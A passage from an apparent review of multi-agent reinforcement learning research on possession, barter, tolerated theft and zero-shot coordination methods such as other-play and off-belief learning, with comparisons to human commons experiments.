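The curves also show that after 500 episodes, each additional agent that did not fire lowered everyone else's score. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were not firing, each additional one raised the scores of those that fired and lowered the scores of those that did not. Presumably an armed agent can easily keep one more unarmed agent off its patch, and that agent then adds to the crowding elsewhere.

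The result resembles the hawk-dove game when a fight does less harm than the food is worth, so an intruder gains by fighting even if the holder fights back. A player hit in the apple field is removed and loses at most 25 of about 1,000 steps of harvesting. The comparison is loose because firing first differs from escalating a fight, but it suggests that the designers may have made deference to holders unlikely from the start by choosing such a short removal. Perolat and colleagues do not report runs with longer removals.

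### People on a similar commons

Human groups have divided up a field like this without a weapon. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), people harvested a renewable resource on a shared screen over three rounds, and everyone was free to harvest anywhere. Groups that could not communicate depleted it rapidly every time, while groups that could talk face to face informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly. Participants who had been in an earlier experiment with private plots made effective rules sooner, but their rules copied those plots. The others needed an extra round to do as well and devised a wider variety of rules.

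The apple-field agents could not talk and saw only part of the field, and both limits matter for people too. In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, Janssen (2013) tested 23 groups of five and found that four minutes of text chat before each period helped them coordinate. But groups had more trouble making effective arrangements when each participant could see only six cells around them.

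Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, tested 33 groups of five students, who could not communicate, on a grid of tokens worth one cent each. In the first round, when anyone could harvest anywhere, groups stripped the grid in 82 seconds on average. Each participant collected about 180 tokens, but could have collected about 540 if the group had been patient.

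In the second round, some groups had the grid divided into five private plots, either because the experimenters imposed it or a majority paid for it. Participants could still enter each other's plots. The computer had a 10% chance of catching them for each token they stole, and the penalty was 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that. A stolen token was therefore worth half a token on average to someone who had never been caught, nothing to someone caught once, and minus half a token to someone caught twice or more.

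Groups that voted for plots collected 278 tokens per person, compared with 178 in groups that voted them down, and their tokens lasted more than three times as long. Thirty percent of the participants with plots never stole anything, even though stealing was profitable at first, but the average was about 16 stolen tokens per person. A purely selfish player would have stopped after being caught once, which takes ten thefts on average, so some people stole more than was in their interest. Participants mostly stole from just across a border, and they stole more when the neighbour's plot was fuller than their own. Being robbed did not make them more likely to steal.

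### Exclusion or deference?

Nobody has shown that the apple-field agents would leave a patch to a holder that could not strike. The armed agent kept its territory in run after run, but the others may have learned to stay away, or they may have kept walking in and getting hit. The results that Perolat and colleagues report do not show which happened. A direct test would be to disable the armed agent's beam after training and see whether the others still kept out. Another would be to move the armed agent off its patch and put an unarmed one there.

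The outcome was also not arbitrary, since the territory went to the agent with the weapon on the open map and to the agent that first learned to guard an entrance on the walled maps. Perolat and colleagues report no run in which occupants gave way to newcomers, which the beam and the walls both make unlikely. Agents fired to get more apples for themselves, and the paper describes no third party defending another agent's patch, a behaviour that later experimenters tried to produce by design. Claims to ground also left no visible trace, whereas agents in some later test environments could mark their claims with paint.

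Agents can learn to defer to each other when neither is stronger. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents on Chicken, a game with the same structure as hawk-dove. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove lost 2. Two hawks lost 10 each, and two doves got nothing. Each agent observed only which opponent it was facing. In each population, agents learned to yield to some opponents and stand firm against others. The resulting hierarchies were largely arbitrary, with 248 different ones among the 300 populations.

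These agents had nothing to hold, so they deferred to particular individuals rather than to holders. Rachum and colleagues found that the pecking orders depended on the agents' ability to tell opponents apart. In the apple field, all rivals looked the same and agents did not remember who came first, so they lacked the information to defer to either individuals or holders.

### Barter with guaranteed delivery

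The apple-field agents consume apples as soon as they pick them, so they can fight only over territory. To trade, agents have to keep goods and hand them over. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built a world called Fruit Market to test whether learning agents would trade.

Johanson and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of what others want or how to make a swap, or even that the other moving things around it are pursuing goals. In textbook accounts of trade, people already have this knowledge. These accounts often begin with someone like Alice, who has corn and wants chickens, and Bob, who has chickens and wants corn.

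Garbus and Pollack (2023) summarise Fruit Market in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Apple farmers produce more apples at a time, and banana farmers more bananas. If each kind of farmer gets a larger reward for eating the other's fruit, both have a reason to trade. An agent can broadcast any of 19 preset offers to others nearby, and the environment carries out the exchange as soon as another agent accepts.

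The agents learned to produce, trade and eat fruit, and they learned something like haggling. An agent would broadcast the offer that suited it best, then lower its price if nearby agents made counter-offers. Johanson and colleagues also changed supply and demand, and the agents' production, consumption and prices mostly shifted in the directions that economists would predict. For example, economists expect an apple to buy fewer bananas when apples become more plentiful. When each fruit was common in a different part of the map, prices differed between those parts, and some agents became merchants who bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive.

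The designers of Fruit Market made theft impossible. Agents could move, produce, eat and make offers, but none of these actions let one agent seize another's fruit. An agent also could not accept someone's bananas and then keep its own apples, because the environment completed both halves of the exchange. Human traders rely on trust, custom or courts for that security. The agents learned what to trade and at what price, but they did not have to learn to respect each other's goods.

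Johanson and colleagues also let agents drop fruit and pick it up. According to Garbus and Pollack, the agents learned not to give fruit away, and exchanged it only when they had the built-in trading system. Other simulated economies had similar systems. In the AI Economist, where agents gather wood and stone to build houses, the market adds 44 actions, because agents can buy or sell either material at any of 11 prices.

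### Exchange around a campfire

Garbus and Pollack wanted to see whether agents could invent exchange using only dropping and picking up. They put four agents on a grid with patches of fruit in the two left corners and patches of greens in the two right corners. Each patch had five units of food per day. An agent had nine actions: moving in four directions, waiting, picking up all the fruit or all the greens on its square, and putting down half a unit of either.

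At each step, an agent automatically ate 0.1 units of each food it was carrying. It got 0.1 points for eating one kind and 1 point for eating both, so half a unit of the missing food could raise its reward tenfold for five steps. The agents also got points for collecting newly grown food, but not for picking up food that another agent had put down.

Days and nights lasted 24 steps each. At night an agent could lose up to 10 points per step, except in a three-by-three area around a campfire in the middle of the grid. The days were too short to visit both kinds of patch, so agents typically arrived at the fire with one kind of food and spent the night there with nothing to do. Unlike the apple-field agents, these agents had a memory, could tell the others apart and could see what each one was carrying.

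By about 10,000 training iterations, the agents had learned to forage by day and return to the fire at night. They did not start trading until around 55,000, and then only in small amounts. After thousands more iterations, the agents in four of the five runs had formed two pairs, and each pair swapped about 1.5 units of fruit for 1.5 units of greens per night. Garbus and Pollack estimate that this was close to the practical maximum, since agents ate some of their food on the way to the fire.

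All these pairs traded in the same way. The partners stood on neighbouring squares and each put down half a unit. They then changed places, picked up what the other had left, and went back to repeat the exchange. Johanson and colleagues explain that reinforcement learners rarely discover such sequences because learning strengthens behaviour that already occurs occasionally, and the chance of producing a particular sequence by accident shrinks exponentially with its length. A single swap takes three actions from each partner. If both chose among their nine actions at random, they would get all six right about once in 530,000 tries.

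The campfire made agents more likely to discover exchange by keeping the same ones together night after night. When Garbus and Pollack cut the maximum penalty for darkness from 10 points to 3, agents stayed out to collect both foods themselves. They traded less and earned less total reward. With no penalty, some agents dropped surplus food, but others rarely gave anything in return, even after ten days of training. The designers did not program the exchange, but they set up the environment so that agents lost reward by gathering both foods alone and spent long periods together with little else to do.

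### Cheats, thieves and strangers

An agent that puts food down risks losing it. Garbus and Pollack tested this risk by taking control of one agent at a time and making it try to cheat its partner. Sometimes it put food down, waited for the partner to do the same, and then took its own food back before going for the partner's. Other times it tried to grab the partner's food without offering any. In every pair, the partner took its own food back in time. It could do this because the agents stood one square apart, so the cheat needed a step to reach the food and the owner could use that step to pick it up.

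The agents guarded their offers more strictly than the immediate stakes seem to justify. An agent loses only about 0.5 points when cheated of half a unit, while it gains about 4.5 from completing an exchange. Garbus and Pollack suggest that refusing to be cheated benefits an agent because it gives the partner a reason to offer something. They compare the situation to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can last if players reciprocate both cooperation and betrayal.

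Outsiders were harder to stop. When Garbus and Pollack made an agent interfere with the other pair's trading, it took food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief. Others would not start trading while it stood next to them, or stopped for the night after the first theft. A pair could be wary of one outsider and ignore another. The pairs in all four runs did leave at least one empty square between them when they traded, which may have made theft harder.

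In the fifth run, an agent began to interfere without help from the experimenters. The purple agent gathered both foods itself and had little need to trade. The blue and orange agents shared a fruit patch, and the pink agent had a patch of greens to itself. At the fire, pink put down some greens and walked over to blue. Orange went to collect the greens, which left pink and blue free to trade. This happened in every test of the fully trained agents.

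Garbus and Pollack then took control of pink and stopped it from leaving the greens. Orange now interfered with the trade by moving onto the square where blue had put down fruit for pink, where it could pick up the fruit before pink got there. Garbus and Pollack call the original behaviour tolerated theft, after a theory in anthropology that individuals with plenty of food let others take some when it isn't worth defending. It could equally be called a bribe, because pink gave up the greens before orange had taken anything. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten later runs in which the patches held unequal amounts of food.

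The campfire agents had no weapons, so this run provides some of the evidence missing from the apple field. Food an agent carried was safe only because the rules included no way to take it. Food on the ground was safe from a partner when the owner was close enough to take it back. Orange showed no sign of respecting food that blue had put down for someone else, and no other agent did anything to orange for interfering.

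When each patch of one food held six units and each patch of the other held four, agents with the more plentiful food gave a lot of it away at first, often for nothing. In the runs without tolerated theft, they ended up trading close to one for one and ate whatever was left over. This was unexpected because prices in Fruit Market followed abundance, which would suggest a rate of three units for two here. Garbus and Pollack do not explain the result. The agents could have put down more than half a unit at a time, but the habit of trading one drop for one drop seems to have persisted even when the foods were worth different amounts.

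That habit did not always carry over to a new partner. In the four runs with two trading pairs, Garbus and Pollack kept agents' usual partners away from the fire and tested whether the agents would trade with a member of the other pair. Regular partners exchanged close to 4.5 units of each food over three nights. Some new pairs exchanged almost as much, but others exchanged only half a unit and many exchanged nothing, although these agents had spent their entire training around the same fire.

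## Training agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, from 2018

The campfire agents that failed to trade with a member of the other pair had still trained around the same fire. An agent that meets a person, or an agent from another laboratory, shares no history with its partner. Since 2018, researchers have developed several ways to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Nearly all of them use games in which the partners share a single reward, so the partners only have to agree on a convention. These methods mostly don't address the conflict of interest that also arises when two agents want the same patch.

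### Codes that strangers do not share

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. The team tries to lay down cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or rank. Teams can give these hints extra meanings, such as "this card is safe to play".

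Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents by self-play, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. Agents playing with copies of themselves averaged 23.97 points. Pairs of agents from different runs averaged 2.52 points. In one of these pairs, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

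Agents trained separately can learn incompatible conventions even in much simpler settings. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, put ten agents on a grid and gave each a goal to reach. An agent got 1 point for arriving and lost 5 for hitting another agent. In some of the 20 training runs the agents learned to keep left, and in others they learned to keep right. Both conventions worked well, but an agent that had learned one did badly when it joined a group that used the other.

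Self-play does not cause this problem in chess or Go, because a fully converged strategy in a two-player zero-sum game holds up against any opponent. In a cooperative game, a strategy's success depends on how well it fits the partner's.

### Learning a group's convention from a few examples

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy was to show the agent a little of how the group already behaves. They called the method observationally augmented self-play. A designer trains a whole simulated group by self-play, but also gives each simulated agent i a small set Dᵢ of recorded situations and actions from the real group. The agent then tries to maximise

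Jᵢ(π) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

where Jᵢ(π) is its expected reward when the simulated group follows the policies π, and the sum runs over the recorded pairs (s, a) in Dᵢ. The second term penalises a policy that makes the recorded actions unlikely. If the policy gives a recorded action a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is about −0.1, and if it gives the action a probability of 0.1, the logarithm is about −2.3. The weight λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much this matters compared with reward.

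A few examples can be enough if the real group has settled into an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating alone. The examples then only have to show which equilibrium it is, and the agent can learn the rest through self-play. In the traffic game, the recordings mainly have to show whether drivers keep to the left or the right. Pure imitation needs more data because the examples have to cover almost every situation the agent might face.

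Lerer and Peysakhovich also describe the effect in terms of a convention's basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning reaches that convention. They proved that, for one simple learning rule, overwriting parts of the starting policies with recorded actions never shrinks the basin of the recorded convention, and that the right recording enlarges it. The proof covers games in which conforming becomes more attractive as partners conform more. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a follow-up by other researchers, adds that starting self-play from a model already trained on the recordings can only improve the odds of reaching the recorded convention.

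The two hawk-dove conventions give a hypothetical example, since whichever starts with a majority takes over. If four of ten agents start out bourgeois, the group ends up anti-bourgeois. If recordings of a bourgeois group lead two more agents to start out bourgeois, making six, the group ends up bourgeois.

Permanently forcing agents to copy the recordings could leave them stuck in a pattern that no real group would keep up. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally they all settle on the same option. If the designer forces one agent to choose A forever, the other four can settle on B, and the group stays split. Designers can avoid this by gradually reducing λ to zero, although a fixed λ caused no visible problem in the experiments.

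In the traffic game, 20 recorded actions, two for each agent, were enough for a newcomer trained with self-play to learn which side of the road to drive on. Imitating the same 20 actions without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

In a second game, which tested language, a speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, which had to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, and agents trained in separate runs did not understand each other. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, which only has to learn three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn to move. With self-play added, the listener did well after relatively few examples.

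The third game was a stag hunt on an eight-by-eight grid. An agent got 1 point for stepping on a plant, and both agents got 5 if they stepped on the stag at the same moment. A lone hunter got nothing, so plants were the better choice early in training, before either agent could hunt reliably. Ordinary self-play never produced a pair that hunted together, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs to create hunters that another agent could join. With a moderate number of recordings of these hunters, agents training under the original payoffs often learned to hunt, and scored higher than pairs trained together without recordings.

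The method should also work for possession. A few recordings of people leaving occupied patches alone could steer training towards that rule, if the rule is an equilibrium of the simulated game. But the agents would then have learned the rule from people, so their behaviour would not show whether agents come to respect possession without human examples. Lerer and Peysakhovich also limited their experiments to agents with no incentive to stop cooperating, and left cases where interests partly conflict for later work.

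### Other-play

Hu and colleagues wanted to train agents to coordinate with strangers without any recordings of play, a problem they called zero-shot coordination. In this problem, several designers agree on a training method, but they train their agents separately and cannot compare the results before the agents meet. The designers also have no shared names for the game's actions and situations, so they cannot agree on a rule such as "pull the lever on the left".

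Their method, other-play, depends on the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave its dynamics and payoffs unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, swapping red and blue throughout changes nothing that matters. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected reward when the two agents follow policies π¹ and π². Other-play instead maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, φ(π²) is the partner's policy after that relabelling, and E is the average over all the draws. In practice, each agent sees the game through its own random relabelling in every training episode. A code in which red means "discard" then fails, because the partner may see the red card as blue.

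Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, they can do no better than pick at random, for an average of 0.1. If one lever is worth only 0.9, self-play agents settle on one of the other nine, but agents from different runs have no way to agree on which, so strangers choosing at random among the nine average 1/9, or about 0.11. Other-play agents all choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

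In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used relabellings of the five colours. They also tested an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable. The table shows average scores for twelve agents per method.

| Training method | With itself | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
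| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play improved coordination between agents from different training runs, with almost no loss in coordination between agents from the same run. Card prediction without other-play helped slightly more, which Hu and colleagues attribute to agents relying more on facts about the cards. Agents trained with other-play could still develop private codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are swapped.

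Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an existing self-play agent, and the experimenters told them nothing about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, to reduce the effect of luck. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and ran out of lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

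The test covered only one agent of each kind. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so doing well with them did not guarantee doing well with people.

### A possession rule under other-play

The following game is an illustration, not a published result. Two agents reach a patch, and each sees a label, "first" or "second". Each can take the patch or leave it. They share a payoff of 1 if exactly one takes it and get nothing otherwise. Both follow the same policy, because neither knows in advance which label it will see.

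If both agents follow the rule "first takes", they score 1. But if the labels are interchangeable, so that one designer's "first" could be another's "second", other-play swaps the partner's labels half the time. After a swap, both agents see "first" and take the patch, or both see "second" and leave it. They score 0 either way, so the rule averages 0.5. The rule "second takes" averages 0.5 for the same reason. If each agent flips a coin, the average is also 0.5, because exactly one takes the patch half the time.

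| Policy | Labels match | Partner's labels swapped | Other-play score | Score if second-comer's taking pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First takes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second takes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 |

Other-play does not favor any of the three, so separate training runs may settle on different ones. If an agent that learned "first takes" meets one that learned "second takes", they get nothing even when their labels match.

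The only change in the last column is that the agents share 0.9 instead of 1 when the second-comer takes the patch, perhaps because the first-comer wastes time getting out of the way. Swapping the labels would now change the payoffs, so it is no longer a symmetry, and other-play stops swapping them. "First takes" scores 1 and is the only best policy, so every run that finds the best policy will find the same one.

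The agents appear to respect possession only because the payoff is higher when the first-comer takes the patch. If that payoff were 0.9 instead, agents in every run would learn to give way to newcomers. Biologists usually explain the rarity of the anti-bourgeois rule in the same way, by pointing to some real difference between owners and intruders.

In most simulated worlds, the two roles differ even when their rewards are equal. The first agent is already on the patch when the second arrives, and eating the food changes the world in a way that walking past it does not. No relabelling can then turn one role into the other, so other-play has no such symmetry to average over and works just like self-play. If both rules still earn a reward of 1, separate runs can settle on opposite ones.

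### When several policies tie

Hu and colleagues assumed that a single policy would score highest when they argued that other-play was the best method designers could agree on. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible policies can tie for the highest score.

Their main example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not. They have to guess in the first round, and then each sees what the other did. If they matched, they can be sure of matching again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each plan averages 0.5 points over the two rounds, and other-play rates them equally. But if one agent plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first,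 and their average falls to −0.5.

In a two-round version of the patch game, also made up for illustration, the agents can choose between possession and taking turns. They have no labels and share 1 point in each round in which exactly one of them takes the patch. In the first round, they can only flip coins to decide whether to take it. If exactly one does, that agent can keep the patch in the second round, or the two can trade places. Either plan averages 1.25 points in total if both agents follow it. If one expects the holder to stay and the other expects to trade places, the average is 0.75.

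To address this, Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule that all the designers share. Each designer trains several agents with other-play, computes a number for each from the way it plays, and keeps the agent with the highest number. In the experiments, a neural network with fixed random weights computed the numbers from a record of play that does not depend on how anyone labels the actions. When each designer chose from 32 agents, the chosen agents coordinated almost as well as possible in both games tested. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that other-play with tie-breaking is the best solution to the problem as Hu and colleagues had set it.

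They nevertheless found it unsatisfactory, because a network with random weights is an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They were more sympathetic to tie-breakers that designers might naturally share, such as a preference for simple policies, which could justify repeating a successful choice. In the two-round patch game, that preference would favour letting the holder stay.

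Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter problem, in which designers can share general ideas about training but not code, settings or random numbers. They admitted that the distinction between an idea and a detail is vague.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether other-play meets that stricter standard. They wrote 22 versions of other-play with different details, such as network design and learning schedule, and kept the 11 whose agents played competently with their own training partners. In Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers use as an alternative to Hanabi, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. However, one team wrote all the versions, and those written by independent teams might differ more.

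Designers may also disagree about the game itself. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) point out that these methods assume every agent has trained on exactly the same game, which is unlikely outside board games and simulations. In the patch game, one team's simulator might give a reward of 0.9 when the second-comer takes the patch, while another's gives 0.9 when the first-comer does. Other-play would then teach the two teams' agents opposite rules. Anwar and colleagues train agents on many slightly inaccurate versions of a game so that they learn to allow for such differences.

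Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that plain self-play can often work without this knowledge if it rewards agents for keeping their actions random during training. They proved that, under idealised conditions, a large enough reward for randomness leads every run to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike. After training, the designer removes the randomness by having the agent always choose its most likely action.

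In Hanabi, this simple change gave better coordination between runs than any of the earlier specialised methods. In Yokai, however, the reward needed to make all the runs agree was so large that the agents played very badly. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough, since agents can agree on a poor policy.

Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, encourage agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects in a scene, much as two people who get separated might both head for the tallest building. They report better coordination with unknown partners than with methods that only remove symmetries.

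### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels, but it leaves others in place, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) addressed these in *Off-Belief Learning* by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions.

An off-belief agent learns a policy π₁ by assuming that all past actions came from a fixed policy π₀ and that all future actions will come from π₁. If π₀ is completely random, the agent infers nothing about what the partner knows from the partner's choice of actions, but it can still use any facts those actions revealed. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green shows that the card is green, but it does not suggest that the card is safe to play.

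In symbols, the agent gives its history of observations τⁱ the value

V(τⁱ) = E[ V^π₁(τ) ]

where τ is a full history of the game, drawn from those that π₀ could have produced and that fit what the agent has seen, and V^π₁(τ) is the expected reward if everyone follows π₁ from then on. Hu and colleagues proved that, when players take turns and their choices include a small fixed amount of randomness, each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. In principle, separate runs therefore end up with the same policy.

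They first tested the method on a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a barrier, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, remove the barrier and lose 5 points, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

Self-play agents use the light as a code. They earn 10 points with their own partners, but agents from different runs lose 10 about half the time when paired, because "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others. An off-belief Bob treats the light as random, so he expects 0 on average from guessing and declines. Alice therefore expects half a point from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes it, and Bob guesses correctly whichever run he comes from. *Zero-Shot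 Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same game to test language models.

An agent that ignores what its partner's choices imply will miss useful information. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the process, using the level 1 policy as π₀ for level 2, the level 2 policy as π₀ for level 3, and so on. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner has been acting sensibly on the facts, so if the partner passes up an action that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to take it. This reintroduces conventions, but each builds on the level below rather than on accidents of training.

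The table shows average Hanabi scores. In the last column, each agent plays with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded games that people played on a board game website. The other-play agents here use a newer network than those in the earlier table.

| Method | With itself | With agents from other runs | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
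| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents scored almost 21 points without any conventions, and they did better with the human proxy than other-play agents did. Later levels improved on this. They also relied more on conventions, according to a measure reported in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026). Level 4 agents still scored about seven points lower with the human proxy than with each other.

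Off-belief learning does not guarantee a single result when players act at the same time. In a one-step game, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the moves during training while hiding the first move from the second player, but they note that the choice of order can change the result.

In a possession game, the designer's choice of who moves first could decide who gets the patch. Suppose the agents share a reward of 1 if exactly one takes the patch, -1 if both do, and 0 if neither does. If the first-comer moves first, the second-comer assumes that the first-comer chose at random, so it expects 0 from taking the patch and 0.5 from leaving it. It therefore leaves the patch, and the first-comer, expecting this, takes it. If the second-comer moves first, the same reasoning gives it the patch. The designer would have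 chosen the possession rule by setting the order of moves, even though the agents would appear to have found it themselves.

### Learning to follow and to lead

Other-play and off-belief learning are designed to make a partner's habits irrelevant. Another approach prepares an agent to recognise and adapt to those habits. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish between what the rules of a task require and what partners settle by convention. When two players must pull the same lever, the rules determine the choice if only one lever gives a reward, but the choice depends on the partner if two levers give equal rewards.

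Shih and colleagues gave their agent a network with one part for the task and a separate part for each partner, so that it could play with a new partner without relearning the task. They distinguish behavior determined by a game's rules from behavior that depends on convention. In the patch game, the game's rules determine who gets the patch when letting the second-comer take it yields a reward of 0.9, and convention determines it when both possession rules yield 1.

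To learn to adapt, an agent needs practice with partners whose habits differ. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) produces such partners by picking a situation in the game at random and penalising the training partners for getting near it. If the situation is one agent standing in a particular corridor, for example, the partners learn to do the task another way. Changing the penalised situation produces partners with different habits. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, but it is never shown which situation is penalised and never receives the penalty itself. The method also learns to avoid penalising situations that are essential to the task, since partners that cannot do the task would be of little use.

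One of their tests resembles a problem of dividing territory. Four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and have to end up on four different goal squares. All 24 ways to assign the agents to the squares are equally good. The table shows average scores for state blocking, ordinary self-play and the best of the other methods tested, which trains an agent with a varied collection of self-play partners.

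| Method | With copies of itself | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990.0 | 77.4 |
| Varied self-play partners | 987.0 | 236.3 |
| State blocking | 982.0 | 957.2 |

All the agents can see the whole grid, so an agent can succeed by watching where the others go and taking the remaining square. The self-play agents could also see the whole grid, but they had always trained with partners that kept to a fixed division.

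Kang and colleagues also used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a cramped kitchen. On the layout they examined most closely, agents from different runs averaged 168 points together. Without the partners that avoid penalised situations, the average fell to 38.

The researchers then had 40 people play one-minute games with agents trained by different methods, without telling them which method each agent used. State-blocking agents scored highest on all five kitchen layouts. They also collided with people least often per delivery, and people rated them the smoothest to work with. The comparison may favour state blocking somewhat, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment but used the other methods largely as published.

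An agent trained only with partners that don't adapt learns to follow. If a new partner can also adapt, the pair may get stuck with a poor convention they could have avoided. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin addressed this problem in *ConventionPlay* (October 2026). They also doubt that other-play suits human partners, since people often settle on conventions based on their own history rather than the structure of the task.

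ConventionPlay builds its training partners in two steps. It first trains many agents by self-play, tests them in pairs, and groups those that work well together, treating each group as one convention. It then trains a second set of partners that can each adapt to some of these conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both kinds of partner. It cannot tell in advance which kind it will meet, so it learns to try a better convention first and fall back on the partner's convention if the partner does not adapt.

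Sriraman and colleagues tested the ConventionPlay training method on a repeated matching game, a game of meeting at one of six landmarks, and a manufacturing game in which two agents divide the work. When some conventions brought higher rewards than others, ConventionPlay agents scored 10–50% higher than agents trained by other methods if their partners could adapt, and 0–5% lower if their partners could not.

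The largest gains came in the manufacturing game, where other agents often got stuck because each kept waiting for its partner to commit to a plan. In the matching game, ConventionPlay agents spent three to six steps trying to steer a partner that could not adapt, while most others started following it within one to three. All the partners in these tests were simulated, so the study does not show how people would react to being steered.

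Testing a partner in these games wastes only a few steps if the attempt fails. The equivalent test on an occupied patch is to walk in and see whether the holder leaves, which risks a fight. In the hawk-dove game, an agent would also have no better convention to steer towards, because the bourgeois rule and its mirror image give the same payoffs.

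## Learning to punish violations of a given rule, 2019–2022

Agents that share a single reward have no reason to punish each other. When agents' interests conflict, as they do over an occupied patch, bystanders may need to enforce a rule against taking it. In Sugarscape, punishment of thieves became less common when it left the punishers worse off, and respect for marked cells then declined too. Later researchers set that problem aside by rewarding agents for punishing, and studied how agents learn to do it well. They found that agents learned to enforce a useful rule faster if they also had a pointless one to enforce.

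### Why a group might keep pointless rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes important rules from silly rules. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people. Obeying a silly rule, such as a dress code, does not, although people may care about it a great deal and punish anyone who breaks it. Respect for property would count as an important rule.

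Their example of silly rules comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke them over a grill, which doesn't seem to improve the arrow. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

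Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules make a group's enforcement legible, meaning that members can easily see whether it works. Someone who wants to know whether bystanders would stop a thief can watch how they react to the wrong feathers, which is much less harmful than waiting for a theft.

The model has a group of 100 members, each of them permanently a punisher or a non-punisher. Two members meet at random, and one becomes the potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then obeys a rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount c in every interaction for signaling that they will punish.

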